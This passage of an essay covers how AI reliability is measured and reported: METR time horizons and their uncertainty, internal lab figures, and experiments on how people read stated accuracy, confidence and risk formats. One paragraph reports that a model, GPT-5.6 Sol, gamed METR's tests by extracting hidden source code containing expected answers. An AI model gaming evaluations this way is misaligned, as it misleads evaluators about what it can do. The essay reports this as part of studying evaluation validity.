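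Many people would want a success rate above 80% before handing over a task without checking the result. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could badly distort it. Extending the fitted curves to 99% would give about 20 seconds for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4 minutes for Gemini 3.1 Pro. I wouldn't trust either number, but they show how quickly the horizon can shrink as the required success rate rises.

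The shape of the curve is in doubt. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

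A 50% horizon also doesn't measure whether the agent fails the same tasks every time. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its outcome consistency on those tasks was therefore at least about 0.67. If it had had a 50% chance of success on every task, its average success would have been the same, but its outcome consistency would have been close to 0.

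The long time horizons estimated for recent models are very uncertain. The task set that METR (2026) introduced in January has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour estimate literally.

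That interval treats the human times as exact, but they are also estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that allowing for uncertainty in those times widens the intervals by 14%, and that accounting for people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is better established than any one model's horizon.

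Evaluators also have to decide what counts as success. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model sometimes exploited faults in the test, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated these attempts.

### Horizons on real research work

METR's tasks are mostly self-contained software problems that a computer can grade, and METR reports that agents do worse on messier work. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one of these tasks was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful.

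*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) presents figures from OpenAI's own research work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses the OpenAI data and similar figures from Google to argue that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in practice. At 80% success, Naam finds that horizons extrapolated from the chart are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's figures imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

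The comparison is weaker than those ratios suggest. The horizons that Naam extrapolates come from the models' scores on a different index, not from METR's measurements. Some of the tasks that researchers delegate may also be impossible, an objection Naam addresses. If 15% of them were, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Still, a gap of more than thirtyfold is hard to explain by impossible tasks alone, and METR expects horizons to vary enormously between kinds of work.

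The 46% is also an average over very different jobs. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs its models. A researcher deciding what to delegate would learn more from those two figures than from the average or any single time horizon.

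## How people interpret stated AI accuracy

A published accuracy figure can change people's beliefs about how often a system is right, their reliance on it (how far they act on its output), and the quality of the decisions they make with it. These don't always change together. Someone may read "90% accurate", believe it, and still ignore the system, or follow it only in the cases where it is wrong.

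### Investment choices and weighted probabilities

Kamada and colleagues (2026) studied how people use an AI's stated accuracy when choosing investments, with samples of 91 and 20 participants. Participants undervalued high accuracy and overvalued low accuracy. They also responded differently to "correct 80%" and "incorrect 20%", although both phrases describe the same accuracy.

The researchers fitted a probability-weighting curve, which relates a stated probability to the weight it carries in people's choices. One simple curve of this type is

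weight = *p*ᶜ / (*p*ᶜ + (1 − *p*)ᶜ),

where *p* is the stated accuracy and *c* measures how sensitive people are to differences in it. If *c* is 1, people take the figure at face value, and the further *c* falls below 1, the flatter the curve. With *c* at 0.6, a value chosen only for illustration, a stated accuracy of 95% carries the weight of 85%, and 20% carries the weight of 30%. This curve can't explain the effect of wording, because it gives "correct 80%" a weight of 70% and "incorrect 20%" a weight of 30%, which amount to the same thing. Perhaps the second phrase simply makes people think about errors.

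Samples this small can show that some people discount high accuracy, but not how strongly the public does. If half of 20 people make a certain choice, the 95% margin of error is about 22 percentage points either way, and with 91 people it is still about 10. Asking each person to make many choices tells us more about that person but not about other people. Investment choices also involve attitudes to losing money, so someone may turn down advice from a 95% accurate system because they dislike risk rather than because they misjudge its accuracy.

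### Fake reviews and a stated accuracy of 50%

In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2019) asked online workers to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each condition had 80 participants, who judged 20 reviews each and earned a bonus for every correct answer. Participants without help were right 51.1% of the time, no better than guessing. Those who saw the predictions of a model that was 87% accurate were right 61.9% of the time, and those who were also told the model's accuracy were right 74.6% of the time.

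Other participants saw the same predictions with a false accuracy figure of 70%, 60% or 50%. They followed the model slightly less as the figure fell, but even those told 50% followed it significantly more than people who saw no figure. On a yes/no question, a model that is right half the time is no more accurate than a coin flip. People who would otherwise guess lose nothing by following it, but they have no reason to prefer it to a model of unknown accuracy.

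One explanation is that people treat any number as a sign of quality. The same experiment supports this with another result. Participants who saw the prediction alongside a review with randomly highlighted words also followed the model more often than those who saw only the prediction.

When Lai and Tan added to the 50% figure that the model "is correct 5 out of 10 times", reliance on the model fell by about 10%, to a level statistically indistinguishable from that of people who had seen no figure. The added words also reduced participants' own accuracy by about 7%, because the model was actually right 87% of the time. A clearer format makes people respond more to a figure, whether or not it is true.

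### Stated accuracy and observed accuracy

In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019), Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach asked people to predict whether someone would want to see a speed-dating partner again. Participants answered, saw a model's prediction, and could then change their answer. According to the summary in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023), people who saw no accuracy figure agreed with the model in about 75% of their final decisions. A stated accuracy of 60% or 70% made no difference, and 90% or 95% raised agreement only to about 80%. Agreement was also about 80% at a stated accuracy of 50%, which fits the result for fake reviews.

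The rate at which people agree with a model overstates how much they rely on it, because they often choose the same answer before seeing the model's. Participants who were not told the model's accuracy changed their minds in only 30% of the cases where they had first disagreed with it. Assuming they rarely abandoned an answer that the model shared, about 64% of their first answers already matched the model's, and its advice changed about 11% of all decisions.

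The stated accuracy stopped having an effect once participants learned, midway through the experiment, how well they and the model had done so far. *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) also showed people the model's confidence in each prediction. Confidence changed what people believed about the model's accuracy, but stated and observed accuracy had more influence on whether they followed its predictions.

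People who use a chatbot at home rarely get a tally of its right and wrong answers, and their own impressions of its accuracy can be wrong. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) tested two simulated systems whose true accuracy stayed constant. Participants thought the system that located objects in photographs got worse over time and the one that identified the topic of a text got better. In the photograph task, people who corrected the system's errors by hand rated it as less accurate than people who only marked each result right or wrong. Correcting errors may make them more memorable, so frequent users don't necessarily have the most accurate impression.

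### Loan decisions and analogies

He and colleagues suspected that people make poor use of accuracy figures because they don't understand them. They recruited 281 people to accept or reject ten loan applications using details such as income and credit history. Participants decided alone, saw an AI system's recommendation, and decided again. One group saw only the recommendation, and another also saw that the system was 75% accurate. A third saw the 75% figure with an analogy to the reliability of a five-day weather forecast, the AstraZeneca covid vaccine, or French train timetables.

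| What participants saw | Participants | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 87 | 54% |
| Recommendation and "75%" | 92 | 55% |
| Recommendation, "75%" and an analogy | 102 | 48% |

Stating the accuracy had no significant effect on reliance or decisions. The spread of scores implies a 95% interval for its effect on correct decisions of roughly −3 to +5 percentage points, so a large benefit is unlikely but a small one is possible. The analogies made decisions significantly worse but did not significantly change any measure of reliance.

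People who knew the subject of their analogy well found the analogy more useful and felt they understood the system better, but they did not make better decisions. People also bring their opinions of the subject to the analogy. One participant thought the weather forecast was wrong most of the time, so that person probably took the comparison to mean an accuracy well below 75%. In a second experiment, 248 people each saw all three analogies, and their reliance on the system did not differ between them.

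The system was right on seven of the ten applications, so anyone who always followed it would have scored 70%. He and colleagues think participants understood the figure but overestimated their own skill. This is plausible, since 20 people in a pilot got only 43% right without advice, but the experiment did not measure how well participants thought they were doing. Users have to compare a system's stated accuracy with their own, so "75% accurate" gives someone who is right 43% of the time a reason to follow the system, but someone who believes they are right 80% of the time will see a reason to ignore it.

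### Confidence in a single prediction

A confidence figure for each prediction can help users decide which ones to check, but only if they act on it. Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, tested this with 50 people who judged whether 15 photographs of skin showed cancer. An AI model gave its opinion after each first answer. Participants saw one of four displays:

- no confidence figure,
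- the model's raw confidence as a percentage, which averaged 88% although the model was right on only 80% of the photographs,
- a percentage adjusted to match how often the model is right, or
- the adjusted figure as a frequency, for example that the AI would call 72 of 100 similar samples benign and be right about 51 of those 72.

People in the frequency group were more likely to switch to the model's answer when its confidence was higher. In the other three groups, switching had no detectable relation to confidence. But the frequency display didn't stop people from accepting bad advice. When the model was wrong and they had first disagreed with it, they switched to its answer in 12 of 21 cases, compared with 8 of 18 in the group shown no confidence figure. This difference could easily be due to chance.

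The counts published for all four groups show how little people could tell good advice from bad. They switched in 46 of the 86 disagreements where the model was wrong (53%) and in 154 of the 289 where it was right (also 53%). Their accuracy rose from 53% to 67% only because the model was right in most disagreements. Better use of the confidence figures would not have fixed everything either, because the model had a raw confidence of 94% in one of its three errors, a cancer that it called benign. (86% of participants had recognised that cancer before seeing its opinion.)

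The frequency display may have succeeded partly because of its unusual arithmetic. The researchers squared the confidence to get the second number, so 72% became 51 in 100 and 90% would become 81 in 100. This made a gap of 18 points look like a gap of 30. The wording is also hard to justify, since a model given 100 cases just like this one would call all 100 benign and be right in 72 of them. With only about a dozen people per group, the experiment justifies further tests of frequencies, but it can't separate the effect of the format from the effect of the larger gaps between the numbers.

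*Communicating Uncertainty in Explanations of the Outcomes of Machine Learning Models* (Zukerman and Maruf, 2024) reports a study in which 86 people imagined living in a retirement village where an AI predicts residents' risk of heart disease. Some read that the AI was "90% confident". Others also read that it had been right about 180 of 200 residents like them, and a third group saw both versions in turn. People rated explanations with the frequency more highly, but their willingness to accept a prediction depended mainly on how high the confidence was (90% or 65%). Because participants gave opinions about imagined predictions, the study doesn't show whether frequencies lead to better decisions.

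### Chatbots that sound sure

A chatbot's answer usually comes with no accuracy figure, so readers judge it by how it sounds. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) compared people's confidence in chatbots' answers with the models' internal confidence, the probability a model assigns to its answer being correct. People who read the models' ordinary explanations overestimated how often the answers were correct. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording of the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people's estimates became more accurate and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

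A 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, measured decisions as well as beliefs. In it, 404 people answered medical questions, with or without seeing answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine began uncertain answers with "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right, apparently because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers. The impersonal "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) cites this sensitivity to phrasing as one reason why it remains unclear how chatbots should express confidence.

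Their own experiment was much larger, with 5,151 US adults who use AI at least monthly. Each person saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about a physics problem, the dose of a blood pressure drug or how to care for a snake plant. Half the answers were deliberately wrong, including one that gave five times the correct starting dose. Along with the answer, the screenshot showed either a confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), a more prominent confidence bubble, sources, sources with confident or doubtful wording, or nothing extra.

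On a five-point scale of perceived accuracy, answers marked as high confidence averaged 3.77 and those marked as low confidence 3.62. Correct answers averaged 3.78 and incorrect ones 3.63, so the indicator affected ratings about as much as correctness did, and both effects were small. Once the researchers revealed whether the answer was correct, the choice of indicator no longer had any detectable effect on trust, while correctness had a very large one. Trust fell most after an error that the chatbot had marked as high confidence.

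People may have responded weakly because they disagreed about what the percentage meant. In interviews with eight AI users, Warren and colleagues found that some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that matched its source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again. That reading is the most dangerous because it leads people to treat a figure about the risk of error as a reason not to check for errors.

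### Warnings about a system's limitations

A developer could describe where its system fails instead of giving a number. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested this with 418 people in the UK, who rated an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. Beforehand, one group saw no example predictions, a second saw confident predictions, a third saw unconfident ones, and a fourth saw one of each. A fifth group also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the AI's assessment a lot.

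This warning changed how people rated individual assessments compared with the group that saw no examples, though not in every analysis. It had no reliable effect on their general trust in the system. None of the trust ratings depended on whether the examples were confident or unconfident. People did not get better at judging the system over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because nobody told them which assessments were right.

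Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered much more than what they had read beforehand. They base this on calibration, the gap between a person's ratings and the AI's actual performance on that person's cases. For ratings of trust, the set of cases a person saw, one of five, explained about 31% of the variation in this gap, and the introduction they read explained about 3%. But the gap would vary with the cases even if nobody noticed how well the AI performed. If everyone rates the AI at 70, people whose cases it got 70% right will look perfectly calibrated, and people whose cases it got 50% right will be 20 points off. In the raw ratings, the set of cases explained 6.4% of the variation and the introduction a further 5.4%, so experience and warnings both had small effects of about the same size.

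### Why the experiments disagree

Stating an accuracy of 87% helped people spot fake reviews, but stating 75% didn't help people judge loans. The lower figure is part of the reason, since people predicting speed-dating outcomes responded only to stated accuracies of 90% or more. People's views of their own ability may also have mattered. In Lai and Tan's fake-review study, about 40% of participants underestimated their score and only 18% overestimated it, so many probably welcomed help. Loan applicants' details look like something an ordinary person can judge, so participants in that study may have felt less need for it.

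The procedure also differed. People judging reviews saw the prediction before answering, whereas those judging loans, dates and skin lesions had to answer first. "75% accurate" may not be enough reason for someone to change an answer they have already given.

In three of the experiments, people would have done better by simply doing what the AI said.

| Task | People alone | People with AI | AI alone |
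|---|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews (Lai and Tan) | 51% | 75% | 87% |
| Loans (He and colleagues) | 43% (pilot) | 55% | 70% |
| Skin cancer (Cao and colleagues) | 53% | 67% | 80% |

(The middle column for reviews and loans is for people who saw the stated accuracy.)

Anything that raises reliance will look helpful in experiments like these, because the AI is more accurate than the participants. The same figure could do harm if the system were less accurate than its users. Even when the AI is more accurate, following it is the best policy only if all errors are equally bad. Participants in the skin cancer experiment first answered "cancer" for 59% of the photographs, when only 20% showed cancer. That lowered their accuracy, but a false alarm usually leads to a visit to the doctor, while a missed cancer can be fatal.

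Stated accuracy figures sometimes lose their effect because people learn whether the AI was right. In both the speed-dating and the chatbot experiments, the figure or label stopped mattering once people had this feedback.

The studies of frequencies also measured different outcomes, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Telling people that a model is right "5 out of 10 times" changed how much they relied on the model overall. The frequency display for skin photographs changed which predictions people followed but did not reduce how often they accepted wrong ones. The heart disease study mostly measured preferences.

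### From single decisions to headlines

None of these experiments tested what happens when someone reads "98% accurate" in a news story and uses the product a week later. Participants saw the figure next to a prediction, on a task the researchers had chosen. In most experiments that stated an overall accuracy, the figure described that task, or was presented that way. A newspaper reader has to remember the number, then guess whether it applies to a different question and perhaps to a newer version of the system. That guess could easily matter more than how they weigh 98% against 90%.

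Headlines may also affect whether people use the system at all, a choice these experiments didn't give participants. An investor or a patient who reads that a chatbot is "wrong one time in ten" may never open it, and so never get the experience that would correct the impression. People who don't use AI probably depend most on headlines, but Warren and colleagues recruited only people who use it at least once a month.

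The laboratory finding that stated accuracy figures affect people who get no feedback should carry over to headlines, whose readers get none either. If people respond to a 50% accuracy figure as a mark of quality when the prediction is in front of them, they may well do the same with a percentage in an advertisement. The exact sizes of the effects are much less likely to carry over, because they depended on the task, people's opinion of their own skill and small changes in wording. A more direct test would randomly assign people to read different headlines about the same chatbot, ask how often they expect it to be wrong on their own questions, and record over the following weeks how often they use it and which answers they check.

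## Number formats tested in risk communication research

Researchers in medicine and official statistics have long tested how people read figures, sometimes in live news stories. Most of the medical experiments concern what a positive result means, which is also the problem with the flagged essay.

### The mammography problem

The standard example is about breast cancer screening, and *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning* (Binder, Krauss and colleagues, 2021) gives it in two versions. In the percentage version, 1% of the women who attend screening have breast cancer. The mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, is positive for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of women without it. The task is to work out the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram has cancer.

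In earlier studies, most physicians said 70% to 80%. The correct answer takes three steps:

1. 1% × 80% = 0.8% of all the women have cancer and a positive result.
2. 99% × 9.6% = 9.5% have no cancer and a positive result.
3. 0.8 / (0.8 + 9.5) = 7.8%.

In 1995 the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage rewrote the problem in natural frequencies. Of 10,000 women, 100 have breast cancer, and 80 of those 100 have a positive mammogram. Of the 9,900 women without cancer, 950 also have a positive mammogram. So 80 of the 1,030 women with a positive mammogram have cancer, which is again 7.8%.

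The reader no longer has to multiply anything, because the 80 and the 950 come from the same 10,000 women and already reflect how rare cancer is. With counts from separate groups, such as "80 out of 100" and "96 out of 1,000", the reader would still have to factor in the 1% cancer rate.

The best-known summary of the evidence is a meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs. According to *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case* (Binder, Krauss and colleagues, 2018), it covered 35 papers and found that 4% of people solved Bayesian reasoning problems with percentages and 24% with natural frequencies. Two other experiments extended the comparison. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* tested medical students on problems with several tests or several possible diseases, and *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers* extended the comparison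 beyond medicine.

| Correct answers | Percentages | Natural frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| McDowell and Jacobs's meta-analysis | 4% | 24% |
| Medical students, one test (Binder and colleagues, 2021) | 6% | 42% |
| Medical students, simple and complex problems | 7% | 45% |
| Managers | 19.7% | 38.8% |

Natural frequencies consistently help, but 76% of people in the meta-analysis still got the frequency version wrong. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018) found in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* that many people turned the counts back into percentages, which made the calculation harder.

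The public may do better than the 76% suggests. Binder and colleagues marked an answer to the frequency version as correct only if both the 80 and the 1,030 were exactly right, so they would have marked "about one in ten" wrong. More importantly, these experiments test whether people can calculate the positive predictive value, but a journalist or a developer can calculate it for them and print "of 1,030 women with a positive result, 80 have cancer".

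A tree diagram also helps. When Binder and colleagues replaced the text with a tree that splits the 10,000 women into smaller and smaller groups, 60% of the 111 medical students got the answer right. Those who answered correctly typically took about 3 minutes, compared with 10 minutes for those who solved the text version with percentages.

### Two positive tests in a row

Natural frequencies become awkward when a second test follows the first. Doctors can use likelihood ratios instead. A likelihood ratio is the number by which a test result multiplies the odds. For example, a flag from the hypothetical text detector multiplies the odds by 45.

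*Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* (Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese, 2025) compared the two formats in a preregistered trial, meaning one with an analysis plan published in advance. Each of the 329 medical and psychology students used both formats, in random order. The problem involved a virus that infects 10 people in 1,000, so the odds of infection are 10 to 990. A positive test has a likelihood ratio of 8, which raises the odds to 80 to 990. A second positive test raises them to 640 to 990, a probability of about 39%.

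With natural frequencies, the students read that 8 of the 10 infected people and 95 of the 990 others test positive, so 8 of the 103 people who test positive are infected. To find the answer after a second positive test, they had to turn "8 out of 10" and "95 out of 990" back into percentages and apply them to the 8 and the 95, which gives about 6 out of 15.

| Correct answers | Natural frequencies | Likelihood ratios |
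|---|---|---|
| One positive test | 36.2% | 21.6% |
| Two positive tests | 4.9% | 10.6% |

Likelihood ratios did better for two tests, but nearly nine in ten students still failed, and students found the ratios harder to understand. The advantage of natural frequencies for one test was clear only among the medical students. Among the psychology students, who are probably closer to ordinary readers, the difference could have been due to chance.

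The students also rated the same test as more accurate when they saw its likelihood ratios, which is a concern for anyone who wants to use these ratios in public. "The chance increases eightfold" sounds impressive even when the chance stays low. The text detector's likelihood ratio of 45 would look far better in an advertisement than the fact that most of its flags at the magazine are wrong.

The writer can also do the second step for the reader. In 2018, Binder and colleagues gave medical students the counts for a mammogram followed by an ultrasound scan. Among women with a positive mammogram, 76 of the 80 with cancer and 74 of the 950 without it also had a positive ultrasound, so 76 of the 150 women who tested positive twice had cancer. Only 15% of students got this right from text alone, but 47% did with a frequency tree. In a second experiment, highlighting the two relevant branches raised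 the figure to 67%, while deleting the other branches didn't help. When the trees showed percentages instead, no more than 13% of students answered correctly with any version.

### What professionals make of sensitivity

*How well do health professionals interpret diagnostic information?* (Whiting, Davenport and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 24 studies of doctors, nurses, midwives and students. Between 76% and 88% of doctors picked the right definition of sensitivity from a list, but explaining it was much harder. In one study, 13 of 50 general practitioners said they understood sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value, but only one of the 13 could define any of them in an interview.

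Participants found it even harder to apply the figures. In the 13 studies that reported this, between 0% and 61% of participants correctly worked out the chance of disease after a test, and most people overestimated it after a positive result. In one study, 56% of participants thought the disease was more likely after a negative result than before the test.

All five studies in the review that compared the formats favoured natural frequencies. One of them, a randomised trial, also tested pictures:

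| | Without a picture | With a picture |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages | 23% correct | 68% correct |
| Natural frequencies | 48% correct | 73% correct |

The picture helped people use the percentages here, while percentage trees did little for the students with two tests. The kind of picture probably matters, because a grid of figures lets people count cases whatever number format the text uses, but a percentage tree still requires the same multiplication. Whiting and colleagues had no accepted way to grade the quality of such varied studies, so the ranges are safer to rely on than any single percentage.

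If people with medical training misread sensitivity this often, a company can't expect its customers to interpret "90% sensitivity" correctly.

### A diagram of what happens after each result

Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews health research, needed a way to explain test accuracy in its plain-language summaries. Whiting and Davenport (2018) describe the resulting "test consequence graphic" in *Understanding test accuracy research*. From left to right, it divides 1,000 imagined patients by whether they have the disease and then by their test result, and ends with what each result could lead to.

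Their example is a rapid test for strep A, a bacterial infection, in children with sore throats. The test has a sensitivity of 85.7% and a specificity of 95.4%, and 30% of the children have the infection.

| Of 1,000 children | Infected | Not infected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive test | 257 | 32 | 289 |
| Negative test | 43 | 668 | 711 |

According to the accompanying text, 11% of the children with a positive result don't have the infection and 6% of those with a negative result do. The last column of the graphic shows the possible consequences of these errors. A child among the 32 with a positive result might take antibiotics unnecessarily, while one among the 43 with a negative result might go without treatment that would have helped. Readers can then judge which error matters more, which they could not do from an accuracy of 92.5%.

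Whiting and Davenport developed the graphic with the people who would use it. Focus groups of eight consumers, nine journalists and two clinicians all preferred a diagram to text, and a group of school students asked for a written summary beside it. The researchers did not run a trial to test whether people understood the diagram. Zhelev, Garside and Hyde interviewed 21 clinicians, researchers and policymakers for *A qualitative study into the difficulties experienced by healthcare decision makers* (2013), and found that people understood Cochrane's test reviews better when the results appeared as natural frequencies. They compared only three reviews, which also differed in other ways.

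The graphic has room for only one base rate and does not show the margin of error. If half the children in a clinic have strep A, the graphic's numbers are wrong for that clinic. Whiting and Davenport suggest an interactive version in which readers enter their own base rate. This would correct the numbers, but it isn't clear that it would help readers. A commentary on some findings of a later systematic review is titled *Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability*.

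### "Halved" or "one point lower"

If a new version of a chatbot cuts the error rate from 2% to 1%, the developer can say that the error rate has halved (the relative change) or that it has fallen by one percentage point (the absolute change). The developer could also say that accuracy rose from 98% to 99%, which sounds like hardly any change.

In medicine, the choice between relative and absolute figures has large effects. *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks* (Farmer, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 57% of patients would choose a medicine when they read its relative benefit, but only 15% when they read the same benefit in absolute terms. In another study, 94% of doctors judged a drug effective when they read the relative reduction in deaths, compared with 68% when they read the absolute reduction.

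Farmer and colleagues ran an experiment on the BBC News website in March 2019, using a real story about mushrooms and mild cognitive impairment. Some people read that eating mushrooms lowered the risk by 50%, while others read that 9 in 100 people who often ate mushrooms were diagnosed with the condition, compared with 19 in 100 who rarely ate them. The 1,093 people in the analysis then answered questions about the story.

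Readers of the relative version who had to guess the two risks gave median answers of 17 and 9 in 100, close to the correct figures. But individual guesses varied widely, and the average error for the higher risk was 16 points, compared with 6 points among readers of the absolute version who had to recall it. This comparison favours the absolute version, since its readers only had to remember the numbers. The more useful finding for journalists is that readers found both versions equally interesting. However, about 80% of participants had a degree, and all had chosen to take the survey.

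People can also mistake a relative change for an absolute one. In *Randomized trial of dentists’ understanding*, 4 in 100 patients with gum disease would lose several teeth without treatment, and the treatment cut that risk by 25%. Many dentists concluded that it would save 25 patients in every 100 from losing their teeth, when the correct number is one. Slightly fewer dentists got the answer wrong when they saw absolute numbers, but most still did. A reader who hears that a chatbot makes "25% fewer errors" could easily make the same mistake.

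The safest remedy is to give both rates, "2 wrong answers in 100 before and 1 in 100 now", so that readers can see both the absolute and the relative change. Absolute numbers can also sound sensational when they are totals instead of rates. Farmer and colleagues give the example of unemployment, where a rise of 18,000 people may sound worse than a rise of 0.1%. The figure of tens of millions of wrong AI Overviews an hour is also a total.

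### Gains, losses and counts

"98% accurate" and "wrong 2% of the time" mean the same thing, but people react to them differently. Farmer and colleagues report that 68% of doctors judged a drug effective when they read how much it reduced deaths, but only 52% did when they read the same change described as an increase in survival.

*Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects* found something similar in patients' expectations. For three of four imagined medicines, people thought side effects were more likely when the text gave the chance of having them rather than avoiding them. They also expected more side effects when they read frequencies instead of percentages. Frequencies make calculation easier, but "2 in 100" may feel like more than "2%".

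*Framing the numerical findings of Cochrane plain language summaries* reports two randomised trials in which neither the framing nor the number format changed how well students and consumers understood the summaries. This is compatible with the effects described above, because someone can understand a figure correctly and still find it more alarming in one form than in another. In their systematic review, *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, Ancker, Benda and colleagues conclude that formats clearly change perceptions and feelings, but they found much weaker evidence that formats change what people do or intend to do.

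### Fact boxes and verbal labels

A fact box is a short table that compares what happens to people who have a treatment and people who don't, including both benefits and harms. It combines several of the better-supported formats, since it shows absolute numbers and uses the same group size in each column.

There is little trial evidence on which numbers to put in the box. Aubertin, Frese and colleagues (2023), in *Efficacy of Three Numerical Presentation Formats on Lay People's Comprehension*, compared three formats in a randomised pilot, but pilots are mainly meant to prepare for a larger trial, not to settle which format is best.

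Better evidence supports using numbers instead of words. In *Words or numbers?*, Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues (2014) combined ten randomised trials and found that common verbal labels led people to overestimate the risk of side effects. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* describes a study of 120 people taking statins, which lower cholesterol. On average, those who saw the words took "common" to mean 34.2% and "rare" to mean 18.0%, while those who saw the numerical equivalents estimated 8.1% and 2.1%.

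A developer who writes that its chatbot "rarely" makes mistakes may give a worse impression of it than stating the true rate would. Readers of AI advertising might instead underestimate the error rate, because they are reading a promise of quality rather than a warning about harm like those in medicine leaflets.

### Uncertainty and trust in public statistics

Organisations often leave out the margin of error because they worry that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested whether it does, in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a field experiment on the BBC News website with 1,531.

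In the first experiment, some participants read only that an estimated 1,484,000 people in the UK were unemployed. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying there was "some uncertainty" and the number could be somewhat higher or lower. The remaining participants read similar texts about tigers in India or global temperatures. On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 with no stated uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence.

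The table gives the pooled results of the four online experiments. The effects are in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual ratings vary. Researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

| Effect, compared with no stated uncertainty | Numerical range | Uncertainty in words |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seems | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
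| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

If the ratings follow a bell curve, an effect of −0.15 means that a randomly chosen reader who saw the range would trust the number less than one who didn't about 54% of the time. With no effect, this would be 50%. For a reader who saw the sentence, it is 65%.

Adding only the word "estimated" did not make a number seem less certain, so it may not work as a warning. Views on immigration affected how much people trusted a migration figure, but not how they responded to its margin of error. Halving or doubling the range around an unemployment figure made no clear difference to how uncertain it seemed. Readers may treat "90%, give or take 2" and "90%, give or take 8" much alike unless the writer explains whether the margin is large.

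The BBC experiment tested a story saying that unemployment had risen to 3.9%. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" made the figure seem slightly less certain to readers but did not significantly affect their trust in the figure, the statisticians or the journalist.

Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the comparison during the covid pandemic with 10,519 people in 12 countries. A range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale and had no significant effect on trust in its source. The vague sentence lowered trust in the number by 0.26 points and in the source by 0.12. In a second study, with 2,309 people in the UK, the range had no significant effect on trust. It also did not make the number seem less certain, so many participants may have ignored it.

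None of these experiments found that stating uncertainty increased trust, but it may have a later benefit. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes a study in which people learned that a covid vaccine was less effective than a government representative had said. Their trust fell less if the representative had initially admitted uncertainty. This should matter to AI developers because their figures can change with every new version or test.

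Preserving trust is also not always the right goal. Van der Bles and colleagues point out that people who assumed a number was exact are right to trust it less when they learn it isn't.

### Which formats suit AI systems

A mammogram checks for one disease, doctors know roughly how common that disease is among the women they screen, and the machine changes little from year to year. A general chatbot answers questions on almost anything, the mix of questions varies by user, and the developer may replace the model within months.

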